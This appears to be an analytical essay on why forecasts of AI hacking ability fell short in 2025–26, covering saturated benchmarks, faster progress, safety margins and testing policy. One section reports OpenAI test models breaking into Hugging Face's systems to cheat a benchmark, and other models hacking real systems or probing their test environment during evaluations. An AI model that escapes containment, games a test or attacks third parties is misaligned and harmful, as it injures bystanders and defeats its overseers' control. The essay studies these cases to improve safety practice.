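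Saturation also removes the evidence that would show a forecast is too low. Anyone who suspected in March 2026 that models were improving faster than their scores indicated had no harder public test to confirm it. In late June, more than two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Irregular released a new benchmark that measures more realistic attacks.

Saturation mainly explains why people recognised the gains of winter 2025–26 so late. It cannot explain the poor Cybench forecasts of early 2025, when the best score was between 35% and 45%, in the middle of the scale, where a test is most informative. A forecaster can't fix saturation alone, but can notice when scores are nearing the maximum and widen the forecast range accordingly.

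### A pace that changed

Every method described so far assumes that progress continues at roughly its old rate. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, which suggests that this assumption failed around when it mattered most.

By a rough calculation, a general change of pace could explain most of the April surprise. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's general index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a company would have made 11.4 months of progress by the old standard in the six months to April 2026, putting it 5.4 months ahead. The interval gives a range of 3 to 10.8 months. Epoch AI separately estimated Mythos Preview's lead on its hacking index at 7 months, with an interval of 3 to 13.

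The two estimates are not fully independent, because Mythos Preview is one of the models that made Anthropic's index rise so fast. METR's figure also covers the year to October 2026, including unreleased models, and the pace may have been slower in the first six months. Still, their agreement suggests that much of what looked like a jump specific to hacking was faster progress in general.

It is less certain that AI caused the speed-up. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and said that this contribution had grown over time. But in a passage that thezvi reproduces, METR wrote that other causes "likely played a large role in acceleration in late 2025", when Anthropic was preparing Mythos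 Preview. AI-assisted research is therefore a better explanation for the autumn models than for Mythos Preview, which surprised people in April.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's attribution of about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

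software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If AI doubles research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast, but part of the gain comes from the added computing power. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the gain to AI. METR's finding about computing power doesn't settle how much of the gain is due to AI, because it concerns the computing power used to train the final models, while Tadepalli's argument concerns experiments.

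The cause of the speed-up matters for forecasting. If AI's contribution to its own development drives it, each better model helps produce the next one sooner, and the pace may keep rising. If purchases of computing power drive much of the speed-up, the pace depends on budgets and chip supply, which outsiders can partly observe.

Most of the evidence that could show why the forecasts missed is secret, and it might not settle the question even if it were public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of what Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

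The idea that progress could speed up was already familiar, because *AI 2027* had assumed that AI would speed up AI research. But people with the same data also had good reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, noted that time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It suggested that the faster growth might come from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If so, that growth could probably not continue for much more than another year, after which progress might return to its old pace. The argument was sensible, but a forecaster who followed it into 2026 would have made a larger error than one who extended the recent trend.

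Anthropic's staff were better placed than outsiders to forecast progress, but the company was slow to recognise how capable its models had become. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a developer with full access to its own data can be unsure whether its models have crossed a threshold, outsiders had little hope of predicting when they would.

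### Which causes have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for under-elicitation, because a model's score changes when researchers change only its tools or its token limit. Raising the token limit alone can increase the score by about as much as a year of progress on AISI's trend.

The next explanation, test saturation, is easy to check by counting the hard tasks a test has left, but it explains only why people recognised the latest gains late. The mathematics of the chained-steps argument is certain, and AISI's step counts rose before any model finished the range, as the argument implies. But there is no step-by-step record to show whether Mythos Preview became slightly more reliable at every step or learned to do one or two things that Opus 4.6 could not.

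Faster progress is about as well supported as an explanation for the 2026 errors, but I would rank it fourth because the estimates span a wide range and the share of the speedup that AI caused depends on evidence that isn't public.

The survey respondents' comments come fifth. In them, respondents explain their own forecasts directly, but only a few dozen people left comments, and the formula that did extrapolate was only four points better.

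The by-product explanation has the weakest support. It depends mostly on Anthropic's description of its own training, and it doesn't fit well with the different trends in coding and hacking. It could still matter a great deal, because if general training can produce a skill that nobody planned, the next surprise may be in an area where no one has made a forecast, as seems to have happened with cryptography.

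## What forecasting errors mean for assessing a model before release

A developer that can test a model before release still needs a forecast, because a test result describes one version of the model on one day. Afterwards, users will build better tools around it, the developer will train stronger versions, and a new safeguard may take months to build. Safety policies and European rules take this into account, sometimes by explicitly calling for a forecast. More often, the forecast is implicit in a decision about how often to test, or how far below a dangerous level to act.

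### Forecasts in the companies' policies

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, depended heavily on prediction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. To keep that promise, it had to notice that the next level was near while it still had time to prepare. It planned to test its models every three months and to keep a safety margin, called a "6x scaling buffer", meant to hold while models scaled up sixfold.

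Anthropic relaxed both in October 2024. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that it lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It said its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

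The time that such a buffer buys depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 8, gives an example in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold "effective" scale-up. At double the rate of progress, the year would bring an 81-fold scale-up. A sixfold buffer would then last

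at the normal rate: 12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 9 = 9.8 months
at double the rate: 12 × ln 6 ÷ ln 81 = 4.9 months.

The figure of nine is only Anthropic's illustration, but any buffer lasts half as long if progress is twice as fast. In this example, it would then run out before the next six-monthly test.

The current policy does not contain the promise to pause. Anthropic separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Under the old promise, a forecast that underestimated progress could have forced the company to stop work. Now the main consequence is that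 it would have to publish an awkward report, so Anthropic has less to lose from forecasting badly.

Anthropic's policy sets four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. None covers hacking, although Anthropic revised the policy three months after it withheld Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking ability. Staff therefore have no hacking threshold to forecast in the main policy, but there may be one in the separate documents where Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond it.

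Google and OpenAI both had cyber thresholds before the 2026 jump, but they handled uncertainty about timing differently. Google set an alert threshold below the dangerous level, so that a model that passed it would be tested more often before it could reach that level. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", so it did not have to predict which one would.

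### A threshold met on expectation

A forecast can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other way to meet it is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

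On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's amended prospectus based the decision on how fast its work was advancing overall and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on anything it had seen current models do. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

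Anthropic had a good reason to use expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that caused it. The prospectus describes much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". In its filing of October 26, the company warned that it might not identify an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened in the past.

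Waiting for an observed doubling would also have given a false impression of precision. The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR read its wider assessment in November and thought the threshold had "already been crossed", according to thezvi. METR's own estimate of the acceleration ranges from about 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is a poor basis for deciding whether a company needs stronger safeguards.

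However, outsiders can't check the decision or score the forecast, which was probably the most consequential one that any developer announced in 2026. As Zinner notes, the prospectus doesn't name the future models or give the size and timing of the speed-up that Anthropic expects. METR saw forecasts of future models' results but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

### What Europe asks for

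European rules include a requirement that is easier to score. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code must write a safety framework that divides each major risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's present abilities.

For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 of the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the framework to include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" in a higher tier than any of their existing models has reached. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions". Companies must state their assumptions and uncertainties, and may use surveys or forecasts made jointly with other developers.

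A probability distribution over dates is the kind of forecast that was missing before Mythos Preview. But the Code sets no limit on how wide a range may be, so a company could answer "between 2026 and 2030" and be right almost regardless of what happened.

Other parts of the Code give the estimates some practical effect. If a company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before it continues with the model. It must also use its best efforts to gather evidence from released models about when models will reach higher tiers. The safety margin must allow for abilities the model gains after the assessment and for tests that understate what it can do, and it must reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This last requirement in effect obliges companies to keep a record of their earlier assessments and check how accurate they were.

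The EU's AI Office could check the scores, because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them, but it may not have had the staff to do so. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wrote in an accompanying statement that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow the frontier of AI development and work out the consequences, and they recommended a technical foresight unit.

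### How wide a margin would have to be

A safety margin has to cover the ability that models gain before the next test. If the tests are g months apart, the doubling time is d months, and the next model comes e months ahead of trend, ability grows by a factor of

2^((g + e) ÷ d).

The developer should then act when the measured ability reaches the dangerous level divided by that factor.

One possible definition of the dangerous level comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that follows the European Code. In the August 2025 version, a model entered the cyber tier if it could succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. METR does not endorse the template's tiers. With six months between tests, the margins would be as follows.

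| Assumption | Growth in ability | Act when the horizon reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | 1.7-fold | 4.8 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 2.4-fold | 3.3 hours |
| The same, and the next model is 7 months ahead of trend | 6.8-fold | 1.2 hours |
| The same, and the next model is 13 months ahead of trend | 16.5-fold | 29 minutes |

This is only an illustration, because it combines two scales. The doubling times come from AISI's measurements of task length, while the 7-month lead and its upper limit of 13 months come from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Nobody has shown that a month on one scale equals a month on the other.

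Even so, on these figures, most of the necessary margin seems to be there to allow for surprises. A developer that relied on AISI's slower doubling time and ignored surprises would have kept a margin of 1.7. If a model then arrived seven months ahead of the faster trend, it would be at about four times the dangerous level by the developer's next tests.

Something like this nearly happened with Anthropic's models. In early 2026, Lyptus Research put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at 3.2 hours. A developer using the second row would not have acted, because that estimate is just under its threshold of 3.3 hours. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which completed all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, though there were only a few.

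If progress follows the forecast, a developer with a wide margin imposes safeguards earlier than needed. A developer that acts at 1.2 hours does so 13 months before a model on the trend line reaches eight hours. During that time, defenders might have to apply for access to models that pose little danger, and the developer might lose customers to a less cautious rival.

A margin is also a poor substitute for a thorough test. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was well below the eight-hour tier with a small token limit but past it with a larger one. A developer could widen the margin to allow for low token limits, and AISI's experience suggests a factor of about seven. Multiplied by the 6.8 in the table, that factor would require the developer to act at a horizon of about ten minutes. This would cover almost every useful model, so it would be cheaper to pay for longer test runs.

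### Whether tests could replace forecasts

Because the forecasts of hacking were so poor, a developer might decide to stop making them and spend the money on testing. A release decision concerns a model that already exists, so testers can find out what it can do without a theory about trends. If a test underestimates the model's abilities, testers can repeat it with more effort, whereas a company can adjust a forecast's assumptions until they produce a convenient answer.

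Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview supports this view. The company does not seem to have predicted how good the model would be at hacking, but it found out through testing in time to restrict the release. Its 2024 decision to rely on observation when it could not confidently predict a buffer looks sensible by the same standard.

The main objection is that safeguards can take longer to build than models take to improve. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example from biological and chemical weapons. On February 19, 2026, the company set a goal of matching or exceeding the combined efforts of hundreds of outside testers with an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards. It finished building the method on October 6, seven and a half months later. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the latest models would triple in that period. A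 developer that starts building such a safeguard only when a test shows the need would therefore finish with one suited to a model with about one-third of the latest model's time horizon.

A developer can hold the model back until the safeguard is ready, as Anthropic did. That costs a lot of money, and it doesn't stop a rival from releasing a similar model in the meantime. It works best for a company that is ahead of its rivals and can afford to wait.

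Tests also become harder to interpret near a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold at the time was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had already committed to publishing an analysis of sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a simple way to handle doubt, because the company does the extra work whether or not a model has reached the threshold, but it works only if the company can manage that work for every model.

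### When the test itself is dangerous

A developer also has to decide how to contain a model during testing before it knows the results. OpenAI got this wrong in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

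OpenAI had been running an internal test of hacking ability. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports that it used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking requests for the test. Epoch AI describes the break-in at Hugging Face as part of an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. No one had told the models to attack the company.

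Assessing models only before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The test also ran without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. OpenAI's rule of treating each new model as potentially High evidently did not make its test environment secure enough for the models inside it.

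The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability should have surprised nobody. The details of the incident would have been hard to predict, but published results had already shown that the best models could find weaknesses in real software, turn them into working attacks and combine several of them. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used products. AISI had also reported that a model accidentally given an impossible task tried to get into the system running the test and set off a security alert.

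Epoch AI made this argument after the event, when it is easy to pick out the results that pointed the right way. But it cited results from several independent tests, and OpenAI had access to at least as much evidence. The argument is strong about ability but weaker about whether a model would use that ability without being told to, which Epoch AI acknowledged was a very important part of the incident. A benchmark score cannot show how likely that is. The case AISI reported was a warning about such behaviour, but one incident is not enough for a numerical forecast.

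Before starting the test, OpenAI had to ask only whether the new prototype might be at least as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, and whether its containment would hold against such a model. Neither question required a long-range forecast. The company later conceded that it had missed chances to intervene. Its report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also investigated why its existing safeguards had failed, and hired outside advisers partly to help identify changes to its technology and procedures. By July 29, it had asked METR and Redwood Research to independently assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

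Because of the mistake, OpenAI was still pausing some of its work on models and delaying the release of Astra in late August while it reconsidered its safety practices, Axios reported. In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Since three companies had the same kind of accident, the cause is probably a shared assumption about how much containment a test needs rather than one team's carelessness.

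Testers who want to know the most a model can do have to give it good tools, plenty of time and fewer restrictions, all of which increase the damage it could do if it escaped the test environment. A developer that tests more thoroughly because earlier tests underestimated its models will also have to strengthen its containment.

### Testing more often, and during training

Testing more often narrows the margin a developer needs, but only modestly. In the example, testing every three months instead of every six reduces the margin from 6.8-fold to 4.4-fold. The margin has to cover thirteen months of progress, and the shorter interval removes only three of them. Seven of the remaining ten months come from a single model that is far better than the trend suggests, and testing its predecessor more often would not reveal that jump.

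Testing more often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic dropped its three-month testing interval to avoid rushed work. Running a set of long hacking tests now takes specialists, expensive computing time and a secure environment, so a team that has to report every quarter will be tempted to use a lower token limit.

Testing when the model changes makes more sense than testing on fixed dates. The November 2025 version of METR's template calls for lighter tests at each doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, and before new teams or tools get access to the model. The developer would also repeat its full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Under this schedule, if a model were seven months ahead of the trend, the developer would find out partway through training, while it could still prepare.

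The early signs that prompted Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview concerned general ability, and the company seems to have learned how good the model was at hacking only afterwards. Regular exploit tests on unfinished versions might have given Anthropic several weeks' more warning, though probably not the months that a new safeguard takes.

Early tests can also be falsely reassuring. A half-trained model has not yet had the training that teaches it to use tools and work for hours, so it may fail a hacking test that the finished version would pass. Developers would have to forecast how much ability the remaining training will add, though they could check that forecast with every new model. Since the Hugging Face incident, they have also had good reason to contain even an unfinished model during such a test.

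### Publishing forecasts and keeping score

A developer could ask its staff for numerical forecasts before each training run, such as the model's score on ExploitGym, and publish how accurate they were. Within months, comparing the forecasts with the results would show whether the staff tend to guess too low. The developer could then widen its safety margin by the size of their usual error, as the European Code's clause on past accuracy suggests.

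It would take many such forecasts to tell whether a developer's ranges are reliable. Suppose staff give ranges they consider 90% certain, but only 70% of their ranges contain the result. With four independent forecasts, they would have a 24% chance of getting all four right. With twenty, their chance of getting at least eighteen right would be under 4%. A team whose ranges were 90% reliable would pass either test about two times in three. No company releases enough models to collect twenty forecasts of the same threshold quickly, so companies would need to ask staff to forecast results on many different tests. They could also pool their forecasts, as the Code allows.

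The companies' main objection is secrecy. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment on the same grounds. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason to hide how a company expects to improve its models, but a weaker reason to hide a forecast such as "We think there is a 30% chance that our best model will pass this hacking threshold by June." Rivals would still learn something about the company's plans from that forecast, and it could move the share price of a publicly traded company. A regulator could keep the forecast confidential until the date had passed, then publish it.

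Scoring would also discourage staff from giving conveniently low answers, but only after several rounds had made the habit visible. A company could collect the answers anonymously and keep them away from the people responsible for the launch.

Anthropic already publishes dated predictions about its own safety work. In February, it set the red-teaming goal with a target date of January 1, 2027, and said it had moderate confidence of success. It later reported finishing almost three months early. A target is easier to meet than a forecast because the company controls the effort, but giving a date and a confidence level would work equally well for dangerous abilities, including those nobody intends to train.

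Outside forecasters cost little and have less reason to give convenient answers, but they underestimated hacking in 2025 and the speed of AI research in 2026, partly because they could not see unreleased models. A company could brief a small outside group in confidence, give it the same results as its own staff, and compare the two sets of forecasts. If both were equally accurate, regulators could rely on the outsiders. If the staff's forecasts were much more accurate, that would show how much the public was missing. The foresight unit that the Code's drafters proposed could organise this for Europe.

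### Planning for the worst plausible model

The remaining option is to assume that the next model will be as dangerous as anyone can reasonably imagine. This avoids the need for an accurate central forecast, but someone still has to decide what is plausible. Planning for the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, a model 13 months ahead of trend, would mean preparing for a 16.5-fold increase between six-monthly tests, compared with a 3.8-fold increase at the lower end of three months. The developer therefore still needs a forecast, but of the rare, extreme case, for which past results provide the least evidence.

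This approach suits testing much better than release. If OpenAI had isolated its prototype more strictly than necessary, its researchers would have lost some time and convenience, but no customer would have noticed. Hugging Face, which had no say in the test, bore the consequences of too little isolation.

Excessive caution is harder to justify at release because it can leave defenders without help. An open-source maintainer who can't use the best model may miss a flaw that an attacker later finds with a cheaper one. By then the developer also has a finished model to test, so it can replace much of its guess about the worst case with evidence. If it restricts the model purely as a precaution, it could set an end date and require its testers to justify any extension with new results.
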